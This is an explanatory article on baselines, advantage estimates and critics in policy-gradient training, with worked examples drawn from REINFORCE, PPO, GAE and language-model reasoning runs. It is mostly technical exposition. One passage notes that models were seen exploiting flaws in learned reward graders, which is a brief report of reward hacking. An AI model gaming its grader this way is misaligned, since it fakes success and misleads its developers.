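# Baselines, Advantage Estimates and Relative Credit in Policy-Gradient Training

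## How a policy gradient turns reward into a change in behavior

Policy-gradient methods are a family of algorithms for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical score for the result, and the algorithm then adjusts the system's probabilities to make well-scored actions more likely and badly scored ones less likely. One such method was used to train OpenAI Five, a program that mastered the video game Dota 2. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, policy-gradient algorithms also popularized the use of human feedback to train chatbots.

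Most of these methods first subtract a reference value, called the baseline, from the raw reward. An action then becomes more likely if its reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below. For example, a reward of 7 makes an action more likely if the baseline is 5 and less likely if the baseline is 7.5. Researchers introduced baselines to make learning faster and steadier. The mathematics puts only one restriction on the choice of baseline.

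Some vocabulary comes first. A policy is the system in training, seen as a set of probabilities: in each situation, or state *s*, it gives every available action *a* a probability π(a|s). A neural network produces these probabilities in two steps. It computes an unnormalized score for each action, the logit *z*, and then a function called softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each by the total:

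π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

The action probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1,000 to every logit doesn't change them. Raising a single logit makes that action more likely and all the others less likely. Because the probabilities must add up to one, any increase for one action has to be matched by a decrease across the others.

The reward is the number that the environment or a grader gives, and the return is the total reward that follows an action. The value of a state, V(s), is the policy's average return from that state onward. The advantage of an action is the average return after taking it, minus V(s). The advantages in a state average to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities, so some actions can be better than the policy's average only if others are worse. Advantages also change as the policy changes, because the average changes.

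### The REINFORCE update

Training aims to increase the expected return. A natural way to do this is to move the network's parameters θ (its adjustable weights) along the gradient of the expected return, the direction in which it rises fastest. This gradient is hard to compute directly because the expected return depends on the rewards of all actions, including those the policy did not try. The reward may also come from the rules of a game or a program that runs tests, neither of which has a usable derivative.

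A small identity from calculus removes the obstacle. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so in a single state where action *a* earns r(a),

∇ Σ_a π(a) r(a) = Σ_a π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a)

The right-hand side is an average over actions drawn with the policy's probabilities, so sampling actions from the policy and averaging the results gives an estimate of it. This requires only the reward's value for each sampled action, not its derivative.

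Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, built a class of learning rules on this idea. After each trial, the rule changes the parameters by

Δθ = α (r − b) ∇log π(a|s)

where α is a small positive step size, *r* the reward and *b* the baseline. The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled action more likely. If *r* exceeds *b*, the parameters move that way; if *r* falls below *b*, they move the opposite way, which is a negative update. Williams called the class REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility," and the three terms after the equals sign are the three factors of the formula in order. When one action leads to further rewards later on, the return G takes the place of *r*.

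He then proved that the average update equals α times the gradient of expected reward, provided that all parameters share one step size. If the step sizes differ, the average update still never points downhill. The result holds for any baseline that does not depend on the sampled action, and the reason fits in two lines. The baseline's average contribution to the update, leaving out its sign and step size, is

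Σ_a π(a|s) b ∇log π(a|s) = b Σ_a ∇π(a|s)

= b ∇ Σ_a π(a|s) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The first line holds only because *b* is the same for every action and can move outside the sum. A baseline that varied with the action could ruin training. For instance, setting *b* equal to the reward just received would make every update zero.

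Within that condition, the baseline can be almost anything, such as a constant, a running average of past rewards, or a prediction that varies with the state. The prediction often comes from a critic, a second learned model that estimates the value V(s). When the baseline equals the true value, the return minus the baseline is a noisy one-sample estimate of the advantage. Williams acknowledged that his theorem gave no basis for preferring one baseline to another, but he wrote that experiments did, because adaptive baselines could greatly speed up convergence and sometimes changed the qualitative behavior as well.

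### Three actions, with and without a baseline

For example, suppose a policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the actions always earn rewards of 10, 7 and 2. The average reward is 5 + 2.1 + 0.4 = 7.5. Subtracting it from each reward gives advantages of +2.5, −0.5 and −5.5.

For a softmax policy whose parameters are its logits, a REINFORCE update with a step size of 1 changes the logit of the sampled action by (r − b)(1 − π), where π is that action's probability. Every other logit changes by −(r − b) times its own action's probability. The table lists the changes to the first, second and third logits, in that order.

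| Sampled action | No baseline | Baseline of 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First (probability 0.5, reward 10) | +5.00, −3.00, −2.00 | +1.25, −0.75, −0.50 |
| Second (probability 0.3, reward 7) | −3.50, +4.90, −1.40 | +0.25, −0.35, +0.10 |
| Third (probability 0.2, reward 2) | −1.00, −0.60, +1.60 | +2.75, +1.65, −4.40 |
| Average, weighted by probability | +1.25, −0.15, −1.10 | +1.25, −0.15, −1.10 |

When the policy samples the second action, that action's logit rises by 4.9 without a baseline and falls by 0.35 with one. Its expected change, averaged over all the actions the policy might sample, is −0.15 in both columns. The expected change of a logit is the action's probability times its advantage, here 0.3 × (−0.5). Because softmax probabilities sum to one, the expected change depends on how the action's reward compares with the average, even without a baseline.

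The baseline changes which samples strengthen or weaken each action. Without it, all three rewards are positive, so the policy strengthens any action it tries, even the third, which is plainly bad. The second action weakens on average only because the first comes up more often and pushes it down harder. With the baseline, the second action's own samples weaken it slightly, but it still gains 1.65 every time the policy tries the third action and fails. The first action now also gets a large share of its gains from the third action's failures.

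The baseline also makes the updates less noisy. The second logit's change averages −0.15 in both cases, but its standard deviation is about 3.4 without a baseline and 0.9 with one. With a step size of 0.1, a single sample of the second action would raise its probability from 0.30 to 0.48 without the baseline and lower it to 0.29 with it. These differences would average out over enough samples from an unchanged policy, but in training each update changes the policy used for the next sample.

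An action's advantage depends on the policy as well as on the action's reward. If the policy had given the same three actions probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, its average reward would have been 4.3, and the second action's reward of 7 would have meant an advantage of +2.7.

The table is a simplification because it assumes the algorithm can set each logit separately. A neural network computes its logits from shared weights, so an update made in one situation also changes the logits in others.

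### Language models as policies

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which the model is the policy, the next token is the action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Choosing a token appends it to the text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the update for an answer is the sum of the updates for its tokens. Lambert notes that many implementations instead treat the entire answer as one action.

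The reward can come from a learned reward model that imitates human preferences. For tasks with checkable answers, developers often use a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of an open language model, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a verification function replaces the reward model. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives examples of checkers, including unit tests, a program that compares final answers, and a theorem prover.

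*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero. At each step, the researchers drew 32 questions and sampled 16 answers to each, 512 in all. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a specified format, such as a box, and a rule compared that answer with the known solution. The researchers checked the model's code with test cases. Another reward covered the format of the response. They avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen models exploit the flaws in such graders during large-scale training.

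An answer in that run could at first contain up to 32,768 tokens, and the reward arrived only at the end. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) points out that when only the whole answer is scored, plain REINFORCE can multiply every token's update by that score, so a decisive reasoning step and a stray comma get equal credit. Williams had already described the case of a single reward at the end of an episode, and he found learning especially slow there because the rule spreads credit or blame evenly over everything that came before. Later methods refine the score. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) uses a critic to give each token its own advantage, while group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used, compares each answer with others to the same prompt.

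Sampling long answers takes a lot of compute, so developers like to take several gradient steps on one batch. This is risky because after the first step the samples no longer come from the current policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), reduces the risk by clipping the ratio between an action's current probability and its probability when the batch was sampled. An action with positive advantage stops receiving updates once its ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and an action with negative advantage stops receiving them once its ratio falls below 1 − ε. If the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, the gradient remains and can correct it. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same objective without clipping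 or any other penalty averaged −0.39, though the average was negative only because it failed badly on one task. Clipping adds some bias to the gradient, and the best setting varies. *DeepSeek-R1* reports an ε of 10 for one training stage, since lower values cut off the gradients of many tokens. At that setting the lower limit is negative, which a ratio of probabilities can never be, so clipping never stops updates for actions with negative advantage.

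### Measuring success and spread

Studies of this training's effects often use two measurements. The first, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If the policy solves a given problem with probability *p* (its solve rate), the chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a solve rate of 0.005, the policy has a 0.5 percent chance of success on a single try but a 39 percent chance of at least one success in 100 tries.

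Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used the measure for Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI. It solved 28.8 percent of 164 problems with one sample each, and 70.2 percent with 100. They also showed that plugging an estimated solve rate into the formula above gives a biased result. Their remedy was to draw *n* samples, at least as many as *k*, count the *c* correct ones and compute

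pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over problems. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* items from *n*, so the fraction is the chance that *k* answers picked from the pool are all wrong.

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. It equals −Σ π(a) log π(a), which is zero when one action has all the probability and largest when all actions are equally likely. The three-action policy above has an entropy of 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three actions. A policy with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.11. For a language model, researchers usually compute the entropy of the next-token distribution and average it over many positions. A low-entropy policy rarely tries anything new, which limits what it can learn by trial and error. For this reason, Schulman and colleagues allowed for a bonus that rewards higher entropy during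 training.

The spread of a policy's samples also affects pass@k. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best with a sampling temperature of 0.2 for a single try and 0.8 for 100 tries (a higher temperature flattens the probabilities and makes samples more varied). Training can raise average accuracy while lowering pass@k. For example, a policy that solves each of two problems a fifth of the time has a pass@1 of 20 percent and a pass@16 of about 97 percent. If training makes it always solve one problem and never the other, pass@1 rises and pass@16 falls, both to 50 percent.

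Research on relative credit repeatedly addresses two questions. The first, which that hypothetical case illustrates, is which behaviors gain probability, which lose it, and which samples cause the change. Researchers can answer much of this by measuring logits, solve rates and entropy. The second is what disposition results, meaning what the trained system tends to attend to or pursue, including in situations that training did not cover.

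R1-Zero shows why answering the first question does not answer the second. Its reward depended on the final answer and format, not on the content of the reasoning. During training, its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition, with one answer per problem, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also grew longer, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in passages where the model reconsidered its work. Reconsideration, which no rule required, may have spread because it led to correct answers, or partly because it happened to appear in answers that were correct for other reasons, and a correct answer earns the same reward either way.

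## What a baseline changes besides variance

Williams's theorem leaves the choice of baseline open, and researchers have mostly looked for the one that makes updates vary least from sample to sample. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004) derived that baseline in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*. They treated baselines as control variates, a standard device for estimating an average from random samples. A control variate is a second quantity that rises and falls with the noisy one and has a known average. Subtracting it cancels much of the noise, and adding back its known average corrects the result. The term that a baseline subtracts has an average of zero, so the result needs no correction.

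### The least noisy baseline

Let g stand for ∇log π(a|s). Leaving out the step size, the update is (r − b)g, and its variance, summed over all parameters, is

E[‖g‖² (r − b)²] − ‖E[r g]‖²

Only the left-hand term contains *b*. It is quadratic in *b* and smallest at

b* = E[‖g‖² r] / E[‖g‖²]

The baseline that minimizes variance, b*, is an average of the rewards in which actions with larger gradients count for more. It usually differs from the policy's average reward, and Greensmith and colleagues showed that using the average reward as the baseline can be suboptimal. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) gives a short proof that using a baseline b instead of b* adds exactly E[‖g‖²] (b − b*)² to the variance, where g is the gradient of the action's log-probability.

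The three-action policy from the previous section has probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 10, 7 and 2. If the parameters are the logits, the squared gradient lengths are 0.38, 0.78 and 0.98. The unlikely third action therefore gets more weight in b* than its probability alone would give it, and b* is 6.34 instead of the average reward of 7.5. The total variance of the gradient estimate is 3.5 with b*, 4.4 with the average reward and 28.5 with no baseline. The average reward thus removes most of the variance that a baseline can remove. It is the value function in this example, and *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) calls the value function the standard near-optimal choice. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives the same kind of formula as b* for language models, weighting each answer's reward by the squared length of that answer's gradient.

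### Equal noise, different outcomes

The extra variance depends only on the baseline's distance from b*, so baselines equally far above and below b* are equally noisy. In the example, baselines of 5.34 and 7.34 both give a variance of about 4.2 and the same average update. But samples of the second action, which has a reward of 7, raise its probability under the lower baseline and reduce it under the higher one.

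Each update changes what the policy samples next. If an unlucky early sample makes a mediocre action more likely, the policy will choose that action more often and may reinforce it again. The mean and variance of a single update don't describe this feedback loop.

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studied the loop in a three-armed bandit, a problem with one situation and three actions, or arms. The arms gave fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The starting policy chose the worst arm about 88 percent of the time and the best arm less than 1 percent of the time.

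They used natural policy gradient, a variant that measures the size of a step by how much the action probabilities change, where the ordinary method measures how far the parameters move. For a softmax policy whose parameters are its logits, sampling action *a* then changes only that action's logit, by

α (r − b) / π(a)

Dividing by π(a) makes the updates for rare actions very large. Natural policy gradient converges much faster than ordinary policy gradient when the gradients are exact, but it can fail when they are sampled.

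The experiment compared four baselines, with 15 runs plotted for each. With b*, the baseline that minimizes the variance of the updates, some runs failed to reach the best arm. With b* − 1/2, the policy quickly became almost deterministic, and some runs settled on the arm that paid 0.7. With b* + 1/2, which gives updates with the same variance as b* − 1/2, every run reached the best arm, though sometimes more slowly. The value baseline also led to the best arm, again slowly in some cases.

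Chung and colleagues say that a low baseline has a "committal" effect. Most rewards exceed the baseline, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever action it just took, good or bad. A high baseline has a "non-committal" effect. Most rewards fall below it, so the policy becomes less likely to repeat the actions it just took and keeps trying alternatives.

In an extreme case with two arms, the rewards were 1 and 0 and the baseline was fixed at −1. Choosing the zero-reward arm then gave an advantage of 1, which made that arm more likely to be chosen again. In 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three increasing step sizes, 5, 14 and 22 percent of runs ended on the zero-reward arm. Chung and colleagues proved that such a policy has a positive probability of choosing that arm forever. If the policy starts with a 27 percent chance of choosing the better arm, the probability that it never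 does so is at least 1 percent for a step size of 0.1 and at least 55 percent for a step size of 1, according to their formula.

Here the baseline that gives the least noisy updates would have solved the problem. It equals the current probability of the worthless arm, and with it both possible updates push the policy toward the good arm by the same amount. Baselines less than 1 away from it also lead the policy to the good arm. Baselines equally far above and below it give equally noisy updates, but one more than 1 below it risks permanent failure, while for one more than 1 above it the researchers could prove only a weaker guarantee.

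In the three-armed case, even the least noisy baseline is unsafe. Suppose the policy has reached probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 for the arms paying 1, 0.7 and 0. For the natural policy gradient, the least noisy baseline is the average of the rewards weighted by 1/π(a), or about 0.51. The middle arm pays more than that, so sampling it raises its probability, and it is sampled 90% of the time. A baseline of 0.85 is noisier, but every sample helps the best arm, because sampling that arm raises its probability and sampling either of the others lowers theirs.

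Chung and colleagues proved that, in this bandit, the minimum-variance baseline can lead to a suboptimal policy with positive probability, while a noisier baseline between the two highest rewards leads to the best arm with probability 1. Baselines therefore can't be ranked by variance alone. The noisier baseline is hard to use in practice, because setting it requires knowing roughly the best action's reward.

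Changing how actions are sampled also breaks the loop. The natural policy gradient method provably converges with any bounded baseline if a separate sampling policy keeps trying every action often enough and the updates correct for the difference between the two policies. The smallest sampling probability may shrink over time, but it must do so more slowly than one over the square root of the number of steps.

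They also tested the effect in a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the rooms next to the start and a goal worth 1 in the farthest room. Over 50 runs per baseline, lower baselines made the policy's entropy fall faster. With a baseline set 1 below the baseline that minimizes variance, the policy got stuck and reached no goal within the time limit. Policies trained with higher baselines collected more reward and kept more entropy, but did not fully converge on the best route.

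### Why the value baseline helps

Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, explained why the value baseline avoids permanent failure. When all rewards are positive and the natural method has no baseline, each choice of an action adds at least a fixed amount to that action's logit. If the policy happens to choose a mediocre action many times in a row, the probability of choosing any other action shrinks exponentially with the number of repetitions. This decay is fast enough that the policy has a nonzero chance of never choosing another action.

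With the value baseline, each repetition of a mediocre action raises its logit by less as the action becomes more probable. A policy that almost always chooses one action earns almost exactly that action's reward on average, so the advantage is close to zero. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is at most 1 − π(a). Over *t* repetitions, the logit grows only about as fast as log *t*, and the probability of choosing another action shrinks no faster than 1/*t*. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the policy is guaranteed to try another action eventually. If the better actions gain enough probability, the average reward rises above the mediocre action's reward, and that action starts to lose probability.

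Mei and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient with this baseline converges to the best policy with probability 1. The expected shortfall from the best possible reward is at most a constant divided by the number of updates t, or O(1/t). Yet the variance is unbounded, because it contains the terms (r(a) − V)²/π(a), which grow without limit as the probabilities of the losing actions approach zero. The variance is also unbounded without the baseline, so variance reduction cannot explain why the version with the baseline succeeds and the version without it can fail. Mei and colleagues argue that the value baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive.

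The constant in the guarantee can be very large. In a simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the best action had an average reward of 0.97 and the runner-up 0.95. The policy began with an 88 percent chance of choosing the runner-up and took about eight million updates to move away from it. The proof also assumes that the baseline is the exact value and, when rewards are noisy, requires a step size that shrinks during training. A version for problems with many states assumes exact action values and a starting distribution that includes every state. Mei and colleagues left open what happens with an estimated baseline, which real systems use.

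The proofs that a bad baseline can cause permanent failure apply to the natural method. In the ordinary method, the update to the sampled action's logit contains the factor 1 − π(a), which slows the growth of a dominant action's logit even without a baseline. Chung and colleagues proved that the ordinary method eventually finds the good arm in their two-armed problem. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) extended the convergence result to bandits more generally, with constant learning rates and no variance reduction, and *Small steps no more* (2025) proved it for any constant learning rate. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) covered some bandits in which actions share features, so updating one action also changes others.

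These theorems guarantee only eventual success, which may come too late for a practical training run. Chung and colleagues found that the ordinary method could also stay stuck near a bad policy when the baseline was negative. The baseline can therefore still determine the result of a training run of limited length. None of the proofs covers a large neural network.

Experiments on language models are consistent with the committal pattern but don't test it directly. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy fell most when training used only tokens with advantages of zero or above, and stayed high when it used only tokens with advantages of zero or below. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) attributes unstable entropy to the usual mean baseline, which a few unusually high rewards can raise enough to penalize competent answers. It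 replaces the mean with a quantile of the rewards, and one setting shifts the emphasis between exploration and exploitation.

### Can one reward strengthen an action forever?

Another objection to advantages is that the same reward can strengthen the same action repeatedly. Two researchers proposed a variant called action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE) to prevent this. (TD, or temporal-difference, error is the gap between a critic's prediction and what the next step reveals.) In their example, a policy completes "We had a" with either "wedding," for a reward of 1, or "party," for a reward of 0.5.

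The policy starts at even odds, and each update adds the advantage to the chosen word's logit. In the ordinary version, the critic has one prediction for the whole situation and replaces it with the latest reward. In ACTDE, the critic has a separate prediction for each word, and the baseline is the prediction for the chosen word. All predictions start at zero.

| Word chosen | Ordinary advantage | Chance of "wedding," ordinary | ACTDE advantage | Chance of "wedding," ACTDE |
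|---|---|---|---|---|
| wedding | 1 − 0 = +1 | 73% | 1 − 0 = +1 | 73% |
| party | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 82% | 0.5 − 0 = +0.5 | 62% |
| party | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 82% | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 62% |
| wedding | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 | 88% | 1 − 1 = 0 | 62% |

In the ordinary version, "party" lowers the predicted reward to 0.5, so the next "wedding" earns more than predicted and gains another half point. This can happen any number of times. Under ACTDE, each word gains its own reward only once.

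The swinging prediction makes the problem worse, but the problem would exist without it. Suppose the baseline is always the exact value, 0.5 + 0.5p, where *p* is the chance of "wedding." The advantages are then 0.5(1 − p) for "wedding" and −0.5p for "party." The gap between the two logits grows on average by p(1 − p) per unit of step size, which is positive as long as both words are possible. With many small steps, the gap reaches about 6.9 when the step sizes add up to 1,000 and about 13.8 when they add up to a million. This is the logarithmic growth that Mei and colleagues described. It never stops because the expected reward is highest when the policy always chooses "wedding," and a softmax policy can do that only with an infinite gap.

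ACTDE stops the growth by changing the policy that training converges to. In this example, the total added to each word's logit equals its reward, so the final probability of each word is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward). The result is 62 percent "wedding" and 38 percent "party." This policy also maximizes expected reward minus a KL divergence penalty with a weight of 1, where the KL divergence measures how much the policy differs from the starting policy.

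The ACTDE baseline depends on the sampled action, which violates Williams's condition. Once the critic's predictions are correct, every advantage is zero, regardless of the policy. A policy that chose "party" 99 percent of the time would never change if its critic already predicted both rewards correctly. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* warns that baselines that violate the condition can make training converge on a suboptimal policy. ACTDE is meant to stop short of the reward-maximizing policy, but where it stops depends on the critic's initial errors.

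An action-dependent baseline can also preserve the original objective if the algorithm adds back, on average, whatever the dependence on the action removes. Several papers claimed that such baselines greatly reduced variance without adding bias. In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) measured each component of the variance and found that learned action-dependent baselines did not reduce variance compared with state-only baselines.

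The ACTDE researchers tried their method on a small transformer playing the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but mutual defection is worse for both than mutual cooperation. The network played against its own previous move, so the best strategy was to alternate between cooperating and defecting. PPO learned to alternate almost at once and did so nearly all the time. ACTDE also alternated at first, with an average probability above 0.9 over ten trials, but this fell to about 0.7 over 10,000 rounds of training. The policy did not collapse onto a single strategy, but it may have been drifting toward equal use of all strategies, which would defeat the method's purpose. The results also varied from trial to trial and depended on implementation details, such as whether the advantages were rescaled.

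The researchers had hoped to use ACTDE on language models, but the models they tried could not learn the text adventure games chosen for the test. The method's inventor proposed it partly because he thought training on human feedback was responsible for language models' tendency to repeat a few favored answers. He later thought this training was less responsible than he had believed, but he stood by the theoretical analysis under its assumptions.

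### Samples from an older policy

So far, each sample has come from the current policy, except in Chung and colleagues' remedy, which uses a separate sampling policy. Many training runs also use samples from older policies, and the baseline then changes even the average update. Its contribution is still *b* times the average of ∇log π, but that average is now taken over the old policy's actions. Because the old policy's probabilities differ from those inside the gradient, the average is generally not zero, and the baseline pushes the policy toward or away from the old samples. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline pulls the policy toward the one that generated the data.

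*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak et al., 2025) derives where training ends if the samples always come from the same old policy and the updates don't correct for the difference between that policy and the one being trained. If the baseline is below the old policy's average reward, training improves on the old policy and can leave several actions with nonzero probability. If the baseline is at or above that average, the new policy usually collapses onto a single action, which may not be the best one.

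The table applies Arnal and colleagues' formula to the second policy from the previous section. That policy chose the actions worth 10, 7 and 2 with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, for an average of 4.3.

| Baseline | Final probabilities | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23, 0.49, 0.28 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 0.31, 0.69, 0 | 7.9 |
| 4.3 | 0, 1, 0 | 7.0 |

With a baseline of 4.3, every step raises the logit of the action worth 10 by 0.57 and that of the action worth 7 by 0.81, and lowers the third action's by 1.38. The policy converges on the action worth 7 because the old data contain three times as many samples of it as of the action worth 10. With a baseline of 3, the policy keeps choosing the best action some of the time. If each round's policy generates the data for the next round of training, the best action's share rises from 10 percent to 31, 44 and then 58 percent. Very low baselines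 make losing the best action even less likely, but they slow learning.

This advice seems to contradict Chung and colleagues, who found low baselines dangerous, but the difference is in where the samples come from. When a policy trains on its own samples, a penalized action becomes rare and stops producing penalties, while a rewarded action becomes common and may crowd out the rest. Old data do not change with the policy, so they still contain failures that the current policy may no longer produce, and a high baseline keeps penalizing them.

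Arnal and colleagues tested the idea on language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, using 12,500 high-school mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The baseline was the average reward of eight answers to the same prompt plus an adjustable shift, and the policy that generated the answers was updated only every 250 steps. All seven Llama runs with no shift collapsed. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training more stable, and they suggested a shift of about that size but called for larger experiments. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) has since compared its own method for training on old samples with a lowered baseline of this type.

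Lowering the baseline can give wrong answers a positive advantage on hard prompts. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives the weights that a shifted baseline gives to right and wrong answers when rewards are 1 and 0. If the policy solves a prompt with probability *p* and the baseline is *p* − 0.1, a right answer has an advantage of 1.1 − *p* and a wrong one has 0.1 − *p*. At a solve rate of 5 percent, a wrong answer's advantage is 0.05, so training makes wrong answers slightly more likely.

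*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* argues that a baseline cannot guarantee stability without risking performance, because a baseline low enough to be safe in general also removes the negative updates. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) defend lowering the baseline on theoretical grounds in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*. They show that subtracting a constant from the baseline has the same effect as adding some imitation of the old policy, which discourages actions that the old data barely cover. With the lowered baseline, they prove that training does about as well as any policy the old data cover well, whereas their guarantee without it requires data covering every policy that training might produce. Their analysis assumes that the shift shrinks as the amount of data grows, and it also assumes a KL penalty, which Arnal and colleagues did not use in their main experiments.

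The standard correction for old samples multiplies each update by the action's current probability divided by its earlier one, the ratio that PPO clips. With the exact ratio for a whole answer, a baseline again has no effect on the average update. But the ratios for long answers can span several orders of magnitude, so developers usually limit them. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, point out that once the ratios are limited, even adding a constant to every reward changes the average update. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes this effect. If the ratios apply to single tokens, however, subtracting the group mean alone generally leaves a bias, which a further adjustment to the gradient can remove. The problem can arise even when samples are fresh, because many systems generate answers with one program and train with another, and the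 two can compute slightly different probabilities from identical parameters.

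## Advantages from a learned critic and where they go wrong

The proofs that a value baseline prevents permanent failure assume an exact baseline, but in practice a critic learns it from the same noisy returns that train the policy. Its predictions are often wrong, especially early in training, and the damage depends on how the algorithm turns them into advantages. PPO usually does this with generalized advantage estimation (GAE). Earlier researchers had proposed the formula, but Schulman, Moritz and colleagues gave it a general analysis in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) and used it to teach simulated robots to run and stand up.

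### Building the estimate

Suppose the policy takes an action in state s_t, receives reward r_t and lands in state s_{t+1}. The critic's one-step prediction error, or TD error, is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

V is now the critic's prediction, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. If the critic predicts 0.5 before the action and 0.7 after it, with no reward in between and γ = 1, the error δ_t is +0.2, so the action seems to have improved the policy's expected return. With an exact critic, the average of δ_t for an action equals that action's advantage.

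A single error relies on the critic for everything after the first step. Adding the next error replaces some of that prediction with an observed reward:

δ_t + γδ_{t+1} = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²V(s_{t+2}) − V(s_t)

The prediction for s_{t+1} has cancelled out. A sum of *k* errors contains *k* observed rewards, plus the prediction for the state reached after them, minus the prediction for the starting state.

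GAE averages the sums of every length. It gives the one-step sum a weight of 1 − λ, the two-step sum (1 − λ)λ, the three-step sum (1 − λ)λ², and so on, where λ lies between 0 and 1. The error from *l* steps ahead appears in every sum longer than *l* steps, and the weights of those sums add up to λ^l. The average therefore simplifies to

Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

At λ = 0, only the one-step error remains. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the observed return minus V(s_t), as in REINFORCE with the critic's prediction as its baseline.

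Both γ and λ shrink distant errors. A λ below 1 biases the update only if the critic is wrong, whereas a γ below 1 does so even if the critic is perfect, because it discounts real rewards that come late. Language-model training usually sets γ to 1, as the examples below do.

### When a wrong critic adds noise and when it adds bias

These formulas use the critic in two ways. They subtract its prediction for the current state, V(s_t), as a baseline that doesn't depend on which action the policy takes. They also add its predictions for later states in place of rewards that the estimate leaves out, which is called bootstrapping. These later predictions do depend on the action, because the action affects which state comes next.

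Let e(s) be the critic's error in state *s*, meaning its prediction minus the true value. On average over what happens next, GAE's estimate for an action equals

true advantage − e(s_t) + (1 − λ)[e(s_{t+1}) + λe(s_{t+2}) + λ²e(s_{t+3}) + …]

The term e(s_t) is the same for every action, so by Williams's argument it drops out of the expected update and only adds noise. The errors in the brackets can differ between actions, and they stay in the expected update as bias, however many samples the algorithm draws. They disappear only if λ = 1 or the critic is right. Schulman and colleagues considered bias more harmful than noise because, with unlimited samples, it can still lead training to a solution that is not even a local optimum.

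For example, suppose a model is partway through a mathematics problem and has a 0.5 chance of reaching the right answer, which earns a reward of 1. The critic estimates this chance at 0.9 because the text so far sounds confident. The model can next write a routine calculation, after which the critic correctly predicts 0.5, or another confident sentence, after which the critic still predicts 0.9. Neither choice affects the chance of success, so both have a true advantage of zero. In either case, the answer ends after one more step.

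| λ | Average estimate for the calculation | Average estimate for the confident sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −0.40 | −0.38 |
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

With λ = 0, the harmless calculation looks bad, and training shifts probability toward the confident sentence only because that sentence keeps the prediction high. With λ = 1, both choices get the same penalty on average, so the expected update favors neither. However, the updates are noisier: individual advantages for the calculation are +0.1 and −0.9, instead of the +0.5 and −0.5 an exact critic would give, and their mean square rises from 0.25 to 0.41.

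The gap at λ = 0.95 is small only because the answer ends so soon. If the confident sentence kept the prediction at 0.9 for 100 tokens, the gap would be 0.4 × (1 − 0.95^100), or about 0.40, and λ = 0.95 would protect the calculation hardly better than λ = 0.

### The collapse of PPO on long answers

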